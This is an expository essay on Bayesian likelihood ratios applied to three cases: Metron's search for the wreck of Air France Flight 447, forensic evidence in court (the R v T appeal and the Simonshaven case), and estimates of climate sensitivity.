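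The Airbus A330 disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. Ships and aircraft found floating debris on 6 June, but three underwater searches over the next year found nothing. In July 2010 the French air accident investigation agency, the BEA, asked the American firm Metron to work out where the wreck was most likely to be. Stone, Keller and colleagues, who did this work for Metron, describe it in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014). Searchers found the wreck on 3 April 2011.

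### A prior map from conflicting sources

The aircraft reported its position every ten minutes, and its last report was at 02:10. Its automatic messages stopped about four minutes later, so the BEA concluded that it had hit the water within 40 nautical miles (74 km) of that position. This left a circle of more than 17,000 km² to search.

The evidence about where to look inside the circle conflicted. Given its speed and flying time, the aircraft could have reached any point in the circle. Records of nine earlier accidents in which crews lost control at cruising altitude suggested a crash near the centre, since all nine aircraft came down within 20 nautical miles of where the emergency began. But the first bodies and debris were found floating 38 nautical miles north of the last known position. Oceanographers could use winds and currents to trace them back to the crash site, but they had few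 measurements of the currents. BEA's *Sea Search Operations* (2012) reports that the first drift calculations differed by about 100 km.

Metron made a probability map for each source. The first spread the probability evenly over the circle, and the second concentrated it near the centre. For the third, the team traced the drift of the recovered bodies backwards, leaving out the debris because they had no good model of how wind moves it. After discussions with the BEA, the team averaged the maps, giving the first two a weight of 35% each and the drift map 30% because the currents were so uncertain.

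Stone and colleagues later thought they should have treated the drift evidence as a likelihood. They would then have averaged the other two maps and multiplied the result, point by point, by the probability of finding the bodies where they were if the aircraft had crashed at that point. If the drift evidence rules out a location, multiplying gives that location zero probability, whereas averaging all three maps leaves it with 70% of the probability it had on the other two.

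### The ratio for finding nothing

Suppose a search has a detection rate of d, meaning that it would find the wreck with probability d if the wreck were in the area searched. If the wreck is there, the probability of finding nothing is 1 − d. If it is somewhere else, the search is certain to find nothing. The likelihood ratio for a null result is therefore

(1 − d) ÷ 1 = 1 − d

Metron gave the sonar searches a detection rate of 0.9, so an empty sonar search had a likelihood ratio of 0.1. If an area starts with a 20% probability of containing the wreck, an empty search lowers its odds from 1 to 4 to 1 to 40, a probability of 2.4%. The probability of every location outside the area rises by a factor of 1.22. Metron multiplied the probability of each of 75,000 possible wreck positions by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there (1 − d), then rescaled the results to add up to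 1.

The denominator is 1 only if searchers investigate and dismiss every false contact. In May 2010 the French navy announced that one of its submarines had recorded signals like those of the aircraft's beacons. The BEA diverted its search ship for six days and found nothing, and the wreck was 40 nautical miles away. Sonar teams had also left some contacts unexamined. According to FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, Metron recommended going back to those "suggestive of debris".

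The detection rate can be much harder to estimate than it appears from the formula. For the surface search, Metron used US Coast Guard tables for spotting a four-man raft, which is about the size of the aircraft's floating galley. The team multiplied the chances of missing it on each leg of each flight, treating the misses as independent. Almost six days without a sighting seemed so unlikely under these assumptions that the team doubted them and allowed a 70% probability that the search had been ineffective for unknown reasons. If q is the calculated probability of missing the debris, the ratio becomes 0.7 + 0.3q, which cannot fall below 0.7 however many aircraft searched.

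*Search Analysis for the Underwater Wreckage of Air France Flight 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2019) gives the probability that the underwater searches would have found the wreck by the end of each phase.

| Underwater search | Main detection rate | Ratio for finding nothing | Cumulative probability of finding the wreck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening for beacons, June–July 2009 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 41% |
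| Sonar to the south, August 2009 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 45% |
| Sonar mainly to the north and west, April–May 2010 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 58% |

The August search had a high detection rate but added only 4 percentage points to the chance of finding the wreck. The area it covered was unlikely to contain the wreck, so finding nothing there ruled out little. Even after all three phases, Metron's figures gave a 42% chance that the searchers would have found nothing.

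### Two beacons in one crash

The aircraft's two flight recorders each carried a battery-powered beacon that emits sound pulses under water for about 40 days. Two ships towed underwater microphones along the planned flight path and heard nothing. To calculate the likelihood ratio for this result, Metron had to estimate the chance of hearing at least one beacon if the ships passed within 1,730 metres of the wreck.

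The team gave each beacon a 0.8 chance of surviving the crash and the microphones a 0.9 chance of detecting a working beacon. It never used a detection rate above 0.9, because estimates from manufacturers and operators had proved optimistic in earlier searches.

If the beacons survive or fail independently, both work with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, in which case the chance of hearing at least one is 1 − 0.1² = 0.99. Exactly one works with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, in which case the chance of hearing it is 0.9. The overall detection rate is 0.64 × 0.99 + 0.32 × 0.9 = 0.92.

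But both beacons were in the same crash, and an impact that destroyed one might well destroy the other. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which a single event disables several devices meant to back each other up. For the case where the beacons always survive or fail together, Metron put the detection rate at 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. This treats the pair as a single beacon even when both are working. With two chances to hear them, the rate would be 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.79.

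The team didn't know how closely the two failures were linked, so it gave independence a weight of 0.25 and complete dependence a weight of 0.75. The combined detection rate is 0.25 × 0.92 + 0.75 × 0.72 = 0.77, so the likelihood ratio for silence is 1 − 0.77 = 0.23. The team halved the detection rate for ship tracks made after the beacons' rated life of 30 days.

The table shows the effect of each assumption on an area that starts with a 50% probability of containing the wreck.

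| Assumption | Detection rate | Ratio for silence | Decibans | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beacons fail independently | 0.92 | 0.08 | −11.1 | 7% |
| Metron's weighted average | 0.77 | 0.23 | −6.4 | 19% |
| Beacons fail together | 0.72 | 0.28 | −5.5 | 22% |
| Both beacons are known to have failed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

If failures are linked rather than independent, the silence is about 3.6 times weaker as evidence, even though the reliability of each beacon and microphone is the same.

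Common-cause failure also limits what a repeat search can add. On Metron's figures, the probability that both beacons were dead is 0.25 × 0.04 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.16. The ratio for silence can't fall below 0.16, however often the ships pass, because dead beacons are silent every time. The BEA later calculated that a microphone had passed within about 2,350 metres of the wreck on 22 June 2009 and 2,000 metres the next day. An analyst who multiplied the ratios for the two passes would get 0.23 × 0.23 = 0.05. If the microphone's misses were independent but the beacons' condition stayed the same, the correct figure would be about 0.17. The slides *Bayesian Search for Missing Aircraft* (Stone, 2017) show that Metron avoided this error by applying the 0.23 once to the whole area.

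### Where the 0.8 came from

The 0.8 is partly a judgement, and the published accounts explain it differently. Stone and colleagues attribute it to survival data from earlier crashes. But in INFORMS's *In Search of Air France Flight 447* (2011), Stone writes that the BEA's data showed the beacons were highly reliable, and that the team still chose 0.8 after conferring with the agency. *Underwater Locator Beacon (ULB)*, a reference article, cites research for the BEA that found a 90% survival rate across 27 accidents at sea. Using 0.9 instead of 0.8 would have made the ratio for silence 0.15.

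The team still had doubts about the beacons, so it gave the BEA an additional map, calculated as if both had failed and without the acoustic search results. The team didn't say how much weight each map deserved. Stone (2014), in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, says a single calculation covering both the wreck's position and the state of the beacons would have been better.

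Metron's published figures are enough to estimate the result that calculation would have given. The underwater searches had a 71% chance of finding nothing if both beacons were dead, and about 36% if at least one worked. This likelihood ratio of about 2 raises the probability that both were dead from 16% to 27%. The position map would have stayed the same, because the detection rate of 0.77 already allows for dead beacons. If the team thought the chance that both had failed was above 27%, it needed to change the 0.8 probability that a beacon worked or the weight on linked failure.

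### The wreck on the two maps

The final search began on 25 March 2011. The BEA sent underwater vehicles to the centre of the circle first and excluded the areas that sonar had already covered. On 2 April, sonar data from the vehicles' 18th mission showed a field of debris, and photographs confirmed the next day that it was the aircraft. The wreckage lay 6.5 nautical miles from the last known position, at a depth of about 3,900 metres, in an area where the ships had listened for the beacons.

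On the map that assumed dead beacons, the wreck was in a high-probability area. Metron's figures imply that its location was about two and a half times as probable on this map as on the map using 0.77. The lower probability was still far from zero, and INFORMS reports that the centre of the circle remained a high-probability area on both maps. If the BEA had treated the silence as proof that the wreck was elsewhere, it would not have searched the right place.

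Investigators still don't know for certain why the ships heard nothing. They recovered one beacon, which failed to work normally even with a new battery. Stone and colleagues conclude that the crash probably disabled both beacons. The BEA considers the test inconclusive because the beacon had spent almost two years under water. In a conference paper, BEA investigators (2012) add that some of the damage may have been chemical, and that the recorder's casing can weaken the signal in some directions. A beacon that worked in June 2009 might also have failed the test in 2011, so the result only modestly favours the view that the crash disabled it. The towed equipment did not record the sound, so nobody can check it for a faint signal.

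### How much one success proves

The quick discovery is good evidence that the centre deserved another search, but weaker evidence for the rest of Metron's method. At the distance where the wreck lay, the map made from past accidents gave about nine times as much probability per square mile as the even spread over the circle. A team that searched outwards from the last known position would also have found the wreck early, unless it had ruled out the area because the beacons were silent.

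Stone and colleagues argue that the failure to use Bayesian methods in 2010 delayed the discovery by up to a year. That year's search started in a rectangle that a group of oceanographers said had a 95% probability of containing the wreck. Metron's own drift map used the group's best estimate of the currents but allowed for much more uncertainty, and Stone notes that the rectangle fell in a very low-probability part of that map. This supports the criticism that the oceanographers were overconfident. But Bayes' rule alone would not have corrected them quickly. If someone accepted the 95% figure and a sonar search of the whole rectangle, with a detection rate of 0.9, then found nothing, they should still have believed there was a 66% probability that the wreck was there.

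The statistician Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, questions whether the technique made the difference, since the search teams also started with different information and beliefs. Welsh argues that a Bayesian analysis reflects only the uncertainties its users include, and credits the people who used the tool well. Stone agrees that the tool needs care, but replies that only a Bayesian analysis could have combined the necessary judgements consistently. Both points are reasonable. Metron could have applied the same formula just as easily while treating the beacons as independent, which would have cut the odds of the right area by a factor of almost 13.

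The outcome also does not show that each input was right. In February 2011, before the wreck was found, mm43 (2011), a contributor to the pilots' forum PPRuNe, objected that most of the past accidents involved short, fast descents unlike that of Flight 447. The position of the wreck counts against this objection, but it is much weaker evidence about the beacons' reliability. Even if both beacons failed, that would favour Metron's survival rate of 0.8 over the recorded 0.9 by a ratio of only about 2.

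Researchers would need to compare the probabilities on such maps with the results of many searches, including failures, to find out whether the maps are well calibrated. Stone lists several successes, including the search for the submarine *Scorpion*, which lay within 260 yards of the highest-probability cell on its map. Analysts made a Bayesian map for Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, which disappeared in 2014, but the authorities called off the search in January 2017 without finding the wreck. The US Coast Guard would be a better source of data because it uses the same kind of program every day to look for people and boats lost at sea.

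## Forensic evidence in court: who sets the ratio

Metron's analysts chose both the prior map and the detection rates for their search. In a criminal court, different people do these two jobs. A forensic scientist examines a shoe mark or a DNA profile and reports a likelihood ratio, while the judge or jury decides how probable guilt is given the other evidence. The scientist therefore doesn't need an opinion on whether the defendant is guilty.

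### The expert's ratio and the court's prior

The expert compares two stated propositions, such as "the defendant left this DNA" and "someone else left it". *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case using Bayesian Networks* (Fenton, Neil and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a crime on an island with 10,000 inhabitants. The defendant's DNA matches a trace found at the scene, as would the DNA of one in every 1,000 people who did not leave it. If the true source is certain to match, the likelihood ratio is 1,000.

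With no other evidence, the prior odds that the defendant left the trace are 1 to 9,999. The match raises them to about 1 to 10, a probability of 9%. If other evidence had already made the odds even, the same match would raise them to 1,000 to 1. A DNA analyst has no expertise in the other evidence, so under the doctrine the analyst reports only the ratio.

People who hear the ratio may mistake it for the posterior odds. If they hear that the match is 1,000 times more probable if the defendant left the trace than if someone else did, they may conclude that the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the defendant left it. This mistake, known as the prosecutor's fallacy, gives the right answer only when the prior odds are even.

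Some lawyers object that any prior probability of guilt conflicts with the presumption of innocence. Fenton and colleagues treat the presumption itself as a prior, under which the defendant is no more likely to be guilty than anyone else who was at the crime scene. *Bayesian reasoning and the prior in court* (2024) also concludes that there is no real conflict.

### Words in place of numbers

Many laboratories report the ratio in words. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes published a guideline in 2015 with a scale for doing so. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, give two versions based on it.

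| Likelihood ratio | Support for the first proposition over the second | The observations, if the first proposition is true rather than the second, are |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 | None for either | About equally probable |
| 2 to 10 | Weak | Slightly more probable |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate | More probable |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong | Appreciably more probable |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong | Much more probable |
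| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | Very strong | Far more probable |
| 1,000,000 or more | Extremely strong | Exceedingly more probable |

For ratios below 1, the expert swaps the propositions and uses the same words. Under the guideline, experts should first decide the two probabilities, then divide them, and only then look up the phrase. Morrison and colleagues argue that only the right-hand column expresses a likelihood ratio, because "strong support" leaves out how probable the observations are under each proposition.

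The boundaries are conventions, and other scales use different ones. Replacing a ratio with a phrase also loses information the court may need. "Very strong" covers ratios from 10,000 to 1,000,000. With prior odds of 1 to 10,000, the bottom of that range gives a probability of 50% and the top gives 99%.

For a simple DNA match, the ratio comes from data on how common the profile is. In many other fields, examiners rely partly or wholly on judgement. Morrison and colleagues cite a test in which handwriting examiners estimated how often particular features occur and were off by 20 percentage points on average. An error of that size can greatly change the ratio for a rare feature. If 5% of writers share the feature and the examiner estimates 25%, the ratio for a match falls from 20 to 4.

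### A shoe mark worth 100

In 2010, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales considered the use of such judgements in *R v T*, an appeal against a murder conviction. A footwear examiner had compared marks at the scene with the defendant's Nike trainers. About one in five shoes in the laboratory's own database had the same sole pattern, so the examiner gave the pattern a ratio of 5. The examiner then multiplied this by 10 for size, 2 for wear and 1 for damage to get 100, but described the result in the report to the court as moderate support and left out the calculation.

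The court allowed the appeal. It considered the footwear data too uncertain and incomplete for such a calculation, and criticised the examiner for not disclosing how the opinion had been reached. It also said that experts should not use likelihood ratios outside DNA and, possibly, other fields with firm statistics.

The complaints about data and disclosure were reasonable. The first ratio, 5, depends on which shoes one counts, and the shoes that reach a forensic laboratory may not be typical of the shoes people wear. If the pattern were on one shoe in 50, that ratio would be 50 and the total 1,000. But the defence can raise this point only if the examiner discloses the four ratios, which is a reason to publish them rather than ban them.

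Morrison and colleagues call the ruling an "infamous example" of courts misunderstanding likelihood ratios. The replies they list include a statement in favour of the ratio approach with 31 authors and supporters. In *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*, Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018) defend the same approach for fields with little data. They argue that even a purely qualitative opinion should rest on the two questions behind the ratio: how probable the findings are if the prosecution is right, and how probable they are if the defence is right. An examiner who says "moderate support" without asking both has no basis for "moderate". This is a good argument for reasoning this way, but it doesn't make the examiner's figure of 100 any more accurate.

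### Whose ratio belongs in Bayes' rule

Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, raised a more basic objection. They are statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and they accept Bayes' rule but question how forensic scientists apply it. For a juror, the rule is

juror's posterior odds = juror's prior odds × juror's likelihood ratio

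The forensic doctrine appears to replace this with

juror's posterior odds = juror's prior odds × expert's likelihood ratio

Lund and Iyer say that the second equation has no basis in Bayesian decision theory, which concerns one person's beliefs. "Someone else left the trace" is a composite hypothesis, so a juror who suspects the defendant's brother should use a different ratio from an expert who has a random stranger in mind. The expert must also choose a statistical model, and statisticians have no objective way to pick the right one.

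Lund and Iyer therefore want experts to show how much the ratio depends on such choices. An expert would list sets of assumptions, from permissive to strict, and report the range of ratios that the models satisfying each set can produce. They call the arrangement of assumptions a lattice and the resulting ranges an uncertainty pyramid. Stricter assumptions leave fewer models, so they can only narrow the range. A court could then see how much it has to assume for the evidence to count as strong.

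Gittelson and colleagues call the first objection a straw man. They agree that the second equation is indefensible, but say nobody recommends it. In their account, the expert explains the ratio, the other side cross-examines, and the court accepts, rejects or adapts it. They also say that experts already test how their ratios depend on assumptions, and they worry about how the criticism will affect courts. Lund and Iyer's argument was raised in an Australian case 11 days after it appeared.

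Lund and Iyer answered with quotations in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022). In one, from 1992, Robertson and Vignaux advise the expert to tell the court "my evidence multiplies the odds X times". Lund and Iyer are right that a juror who heard this would take it as an instruction to use the expert's number. Both sides now reject the second equation, so the remaining dispute is over how experts should phrase their evidence and what else they should disclose.

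Lund and Iyer propose that jurors treat the expert's statement as a piece of evidence. A juror would ask how probable the statement would be if the defendant left the trace, and how probable if someone else did. Suppose an expert reports a DNA match to a profile that one person in a million has, and the juror thinks a laboratory mix-up would produce a false match for one innocent suspect in 1,000. The probability of a reported match if the defendant is not the source is then 0.001 plus about 0.000001. If a true source is sure to match, the juror's likelihood ratio is about 1,000, compared with the expert's ratio of a million.

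In this example, the juror's ratio could change a lot with better data on laboratory errors but hardly at all with better data on the profile's rarity. Lund and Iyer therefore want experts to report how their methods perform in tests where the organisers know the right answer, much as geneticists check an assay on known variants.

Gittelson and colleagues raise a separate objection to the demand to show uncertainty about the ratio. They say a likelihood ratio has no "true value" for the expert to be uncertain about, because it describes what somebody knows. The mathematician Ronald Meester agrees in *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court* (Meester, 2019). If nobody knows exactly how common a DNA profile is, the expert averages over the possible frequencies and gets one ratio. More data would give a different ratio, based on different knowledge, rather than a better estimate of the old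 one.

Others treat the ratio as an estimate and put an interval around it. *Avoiding overstating the strength of forensic evidence* sets out both views and describes methods that give a value closer to 1 when the sample is small. A single ratio may be enough for a juror who has to decide today, but a court deciding whether to order more tests also needs to know how much the ratio might change.

### One killing, two calculations

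The experts in these disputes report on single items of evidence, but some scholars have calculated the probability of guilt for a whole case. *Editors' Review and Introduction*, by Prakken, Bex and Mackor, presents six analyses of one Dutch case, all based on the same translated rulings and appeal arguments. None of the analysts had the complete case file.

In 2011 a woman died violently in a recreational area near the village of Simonshaven, where she had been walking with her estranged husband. He said a man had jumped out of the bushes and knocked him unconscious, and that he woke to find her dead. A court convicted him of manslaughter. It later emerged that another man had killed three women in the area, hiding in pits he had dug. Investigators found nothing to connect this man with the Simonshaven death, and the appeal court convicted the husband again.

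In *De-Biasing Legal Fact-Finders with Bayesian Thinking*, Dahlman (2020) listed the evidence as ratios to multiply. When items depended on each other, Dahlman either applied the chain rule or gave the whole group one ratio. The product did not reach proof beyond reasonable doubt. Dahlman also used the list to look for errors in the courts' reasoning, and concluded that the courts had sometimes neglected how probable the evidence would be if the husband were innocent.

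Fenton and colleagues built a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect variables that directly affect one another. Each variable has probabilities for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it, and software updates the probabilities throughout the diagram when an item of evidence is added. Four people built the network in about 24 hours of work. The table shows their probability of guilt after each step and the approximate likelihood ratio implied by each change.

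| Evidence added | Probability of guilt | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | |
| He had a motive and was physically capable | 21% | 25 |
| Associates said he owned the type of gun; a witness saw a car where he might have dumped it | 53% | 4 |
| Forensic evidence on the gun | 93% | 12 |
| A witness saw the couple making love in a car, but he said they were walking | 96% | 2 |
| Police handled the scene poorly and found no man in the bushes | 80% | 1/6 |
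| Similarities to the other killings, and his statement that a man in the bushes killed her | 46% | 1/5 |
| The other killer did not fit his description of the attacker | 74% | 3 |

Each ratio is conditional on the rows above it, so you can read the network as a list like Dahlman's. Meester points out that this is true of any Bayesian network. The diagram's advantage is that it keeps track of the dependence. The husband's credibility is a single variable connected to several of his statements. When a witness contradicts him about the car, his credibility falls, and the network automatically reduces the weight of his account of the attacker. Dahlman would have to make each of these adjustments by hand.

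The network also shows how doubts about a source weaken its evidence. In one of its tables, a statement has a ratio of 99 if the speaker is credible and 1 if not. Fenton and colleagues gave the passing witnesses a 90% chance of being credible and the husband's associates a 30% chance. If a speaker who isn't credible is equally likely to say either thing, a passing witness's statement has a ratio of about 16 and an associate's has a ratio of less than 2.

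Their final figure of 74% is below the 95% they take as the threshold for conviction, but it rises to just over 95% if they assume that only ten people were in the woods. Prakken and colleagues think Dahlman's result might also have passed the threshold with a prior based on the number of people who had the opportunity to commit the crime, a method Dahlman had helped to develop. Both findings against conviction may therefore depend on the prior, the one number that forensic doctrine leaves to the court.

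Verheij's *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case With and Without Probabilities* ranks the possible scenarios instead of assigning them specific numbers. Guilt is beyond reasonable doubt in this analysis, but Verheij was reconstructing the appeal court's reasoning, not judging the case independently.

### "Why 5? Why not 25?"

Meester accepts much of Dahlman's criticism of the courts but objects to the numbers. Dahlman wrote that one bundle of evidence must be more likely if the husband was guilty, and estimated that it was five times more likely. Meester asks, "Why 5? Why not 25? Why not 2?" Dahlman gives no argument for the choice, and Meester doubts that anyone could. This uncertainty grows quickly when an analyst multiplies ratios. If each of ten ratios could reasonably be half or double the stated figure, the highest possible product is about a million times the lowest.

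Fenton and colleagues tried to answer this kind of objection by varying their inputs. Their network has 99 independent probabilities, and only seven of them could raise the probability of guilt above 95% if changed alone. That is reassuring about an error in any single probability, but it doesn't cover several moderate errors in the same direction. Meester adds that varying the inputs doesn't test the structure of the diagram. Another team would draw a different diagram, and Dahlman's own unpublished network was very different.

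The network also has a technical fault. It has separate variables for "the husband killed her" and "the man in the bushes killed her", and exactly one of them should be true. Meester reports that the team enforced this with a shortcut they knew was incorrect, believing the error was small. *Modelling competing legal arguments using Bayesian model comparison and averaging* proposes comparing separate models for the prosecution and the defence. Somebody must then choose prior probabilities for the models, which brings back the problem of unsupported numbers.

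Fenton and colleagues reply that judges and jurors have to make these judgements anyway, and that writing them down lets others challenge them. Two Dutch trials support part of this defence. *Argument schemes for discussing Bayesian modellings of complex criminal cases* (Prakken) describes reports that a climate physicist wrote for the prosecution. The courts had appointed Prakken to assess the reports, so the account comes from a participant.

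One trial concerned six people accused of killing a woman in a restaurant in Breda in 1993. The physicist put the probability that at least one of them was involved at 99.7% or more. One item of evidence was that two of the accused women worked in a snack bar next door. The physicist estimated the probability of this at 1 in 500 if all six were innocent and at 1 if the guilt hypothesis was true, giving a likelihood ratio of 500. The physicist reasoned that some of the women had lured the victim to the restaurant, so working next door was a necessary part of the crime, like a burglar's possession of the key.

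Prakken answered that someone who worked elsewhere could have lured the victim just as well, and that the third accused woman did work elsewhere. So the probability of the evidence given guilt can't be 1. If it were 1 in 50, for example, the ratio would be 10. Prakken could identify the error because the physicist had written down both probabilities in the ratio.

The other trial concerned a series of small fires in the town of Oosterland. The physicist estimated that 15 such fires within six months had at most a one-in-a-million chance if they were unrelated, and concluded that they must be related. Prakken identified this as the prosecutor's fallacy. If the fires were just as improbable assuming they were related, the likelihood ratio would be 1. The physicist also multiplied the ratios as if all the items of evidence were independent.

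Both courts disregarded the physicist's conclusions and convicted on other grounds, though the Oosterland court convicted for only seven of the fires. Meester counts at least five Dutch cases in which courts dismissed Bayesian reports on a whole case. One court said that numbers create "an impression of objectivity". Meester fears that these rejections will make judges distrust likelihood ratios even for DNA, where the data support them. In casework, Meester uses Bayesian logic to structure the argument and gives numbers only when they are well founded. Hampson's *Combatting Bayesian Criticism* similarly offers judges a checklist of questions that requires no numbers. Either approach would catch the fallacy in the Oosterland report, but neither lets two judges measure how much they disagree about an item of evidence.

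### What lay people take from a ratio

Experiments suggest that lay people give a likelihood ratio far less weight than the expert intends. Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers in which participants received numerical likelihood ratios, sometimes alongside other formats. In many of the experiments, researchers asked participants for the odds or probability of guilt before and after presenting the forensic evidence. Dividing the posterior odds by the prior odds gives the effective ratio, which is the weight the participant actually gave the evidence. Someone whose odds rise from 1:4 to 2:1 has an effective ratio of 8.

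When participants were presented with a ratio of one million, their median effective ratio was often below ten. They usually gave more weight to higher ratios, but the weight may have increased in only one step. In one experiment, they gave similar weight to 5 and 55, and similar weight to 550, 5,500 and 550,000, with a jump between 55 and 550. Morrison and colleagues suggest a threshold between 100 and 450, though few experiments used enough different values to test this.

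Low effective ratios don't prove that participants misunderstood the testimony. Lund and Iyer argue that jurors should allow for the chance that the expert is wrong. In one experiment, participants gave the same ratio less weight for shoe marks than for DNA, and in another they gave more weight to experts whose testimony they rated highly. But to treat a ratio of a million as ten, a juror would have to think that one innocent suspect in ten would face such testimony, which is hard to justify for DNA. The design of the experiments may account for some of the gap between the stated and effective ratios, because in seven of the papers participants judged guilt, while the ratio concerned only who had left the trace.

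People can misread verbal statements about weak evidence. In one experiment, 64% of participants who read that the evidence gave "weak or limited" support to a proposition treated it as evidence against that proposition. The figure was 32% among those who also saw the whole verbal scale and 13% among those who received a number. An expert who uses the phrase alone may therefore lead many jurors to make the same mistake.

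The prosecutor's fallacy is harder to measure. When researchers showed people a statement containing the fallacy and asked whether it was correct, up to 93% failed to reject it. When they inferred the fallacy from participants' own odds, they found it in 2% to 17%. Morrison and colleagues suspect that many people in the first kind of test agreed with wording that merely resembled the testimony.

Explaining likelihood ratios to participants has helped little so far. In a 2025 experiment with video testimony, 7 of the 232 people who heard an explanation updated their odds as Bayes' rule requires, compared with 2 of the 272 who heard none. These counts leave out people who started at even odds, because the prosecutor's fallacy then gives the same answer as Bayes' rule. None of the 17 papers tested verbal likelihood ratios, the phrases in the right-hand column of the scale, so there is no evidence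 yet on whether jurors understand "much more probable" better than "strong support".

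## Climate sensitivity: one framework, two answers

In court, a likelihood ratio compares two propositions, but many questions about risk require estimating a quantity, such as climate sensitivity. This is the eventual rise in the Earth's average surface temperature if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. A committee of American scientists put it at 1.5 to 4.5°C in 1979. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, gave the same range in 2013, with at least a 66% probability that it contains the true value.

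In *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (2020), Sherwood, Webb and colleagues combined the evidence in a Bayesian calculation and reached a central estimate of 3.1°C, with a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9°C. In 2022 Nicholas Lewis used almost the same equations with different inputs and a different statistical method, and got 2.16°C, with a 66% range of 1.75 to 2.7°C. The two ranges overlap by only 0.1°C. According to the blog post *Important new paper challenges IPCC's claims about climate sensitivity* (2022), most of the climate models in the IPCC's 2021 report have sensitivities above Lewis's likely range. Sherwood and colleagues cite an estimate that halving the uncertainty in climate sensitivity would save an average of $10 trillion if governments made the best use of the information.

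### From a ratio to a curve

When a quantity can take many values, each item of evidence has a likelihood for every value, which is the probability of the evidence if that value is true. Plotting these likelihoods gives a curve. The likelihood ratio between two values is the curve's height at one divided by its height at the other. Only the ratios matter, so analysts usually scale the curve to peak at 1.

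In Sherwood and colleagues' assessment, the curve for evidence from ice ages peaks near 2.5°C. Its height is about 0.1 at 1°C and 0.35 at 6°C, so this evidence favours 6°C over 1°C by a ratio of 3.5. The curve for past warm periods has heights of about 0.2 and 0.4 at the same values, a ratio of 2. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, together they favour 6°C over 1°C by a ratio of 7. Multiplying the curves point by point gives the combined ratio for every pair of values.

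Lines of evidence can be consistent even if their curves look different. If one shows that the sensitivity is above 3°C and another shows that it is between 0 and 4°C, the sensitivity is between 3 and 4°C.

A likelihood ratio comparing two exact values of climate sensitivity doesn't require a prior. But a range such as "above 4.5°C" is a composite hypothesis, so calculating its probability requires a prior over all possible values of climate sensitivity.

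### What an extreme value would require

Before anyone drew these curves, Stevens, Sherwood and colleagues proposed in *Prospects for narrowing bounds on Earth's equilibrium climate sensitivity* (2016) that scientists develop "storylines" and try to refute them. A storyline sets out everything that would have to be true, given the evidence, for the sensitivity to be very low or very high. Scientists can then try to rule out extreme values instead of arguing for a favourite one.

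For example, a sensitivity as low as 1°C requires that the last ice age was only 3°C colder than the centuries before industrialisation, at the low end of the estimates. It also requires that the ice sheets affected the Earth's energy balance two to four times as strongly as in typical reconstructions. A sensitivity of 6°C requires that the ice age was 7°C colder and that the ice sheets' effect was less than half of what most studies estimate. Sherwood and colleagues express how poorly these two storylines fit the evidence as likelihoods of 0.1 and 0.35. A reader who distrusts those numbers can still investigate how cold the ice age was and how large the ice sheets' effect was.

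### Three lines of evidence

Climate sensitivity depends on the forcing and the net feedback. The forcing is the extra energy that doubled carbon dioxide traps, which Sherwood and colleagues put at about 4.0 watts per square metre. The net feedback is the extra energy the planet loses to space for each degree of warming. Dividing the forcing by the net feedback gives the warming needed to restore the planet's energy balance.

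The first line of evidence is the physical processes behind the feedback. Sherwood and colleagues added up six components, including the effects of clouds, water vapour, and snow and ice. The total was 1.30 watts per square metre per degree, with a standard deviation of 0.44, which gives a sensitivity of about 3.1°C (4.0 ÷ 1.30). The sensitivity falls to 2.3°C if the feedback is one standard deviation stronger and rises to 4.7°C if it is one weaker. This asymmetry is one reason high values are hard to rule out.

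The record of warming since the nineteenth century counts most strongly against low values, but does little to rule out high ones. Aerosols, small particles from pollution and other sources, have cooled the planet and offset some of the warming. If they offset a lot, the sensitivity could be very high. The record may also mislead because the amount of heat that escapes to space depends on which parts of the ocean warm most, which is known as the "pattern effect". Climate models suggest that the historical pattern made the planet look less sensitive than it will be in the long run.

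Evidence from past climates counts most strongly against high values, mainly because a very sensitive planet should have cooled more than Earth did in the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago. Sherwood and colleagues also used the mid-Pliocene, a period about three million years ago when the planet was 1 to 5°C warmer than before industrialisation.

To combine the three lines, they calculated

posterior probability of a value ∝ prior × process likelihood × historical likelihood × past-climate likelihood

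where ∝ means "is proportional to", and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The process likelihood isn't entirely separate from the prior, because each total is itself a composite of many combinations of the six feedbacks.

### Dropping a line of evidence

Sherwood and colleagues repeated the calculation without each line of evidence in turn, and with a different prior. All the values are in °C.

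| Calculation | Median | 66% range | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All evidence | 3.1 | 2.6–3.9 | 2.3–4.7 |
| Without physical processes | 3.1 | 2.4–4.1 | 2.0–5.2 |
| Without the historical record | 2.9 | 2.3–3.7 | 2.0–4.6 |
| Without past warm periods | 3.1 | 2.5–4.0 | 2.2–5.1 |
| Without past cold periods | 3.2 | 2.6–4.1 | 2.3–5.1 |
| Without any past climates | 3.3 | 2.6–4.6 | 2.2–6.4 |
| All evidence, different prior | 3.5 | 2.8–4.5 | 2.4–5.7 |

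The median hardly moves when one line of evidence is left out, so the central estimate doesn't depend on any single line. The upper limit is less secure. It rises from 4.7 to 6.4°C without the evidence from past climates, and to 5.7°C with the other prior even with all the evidence included.

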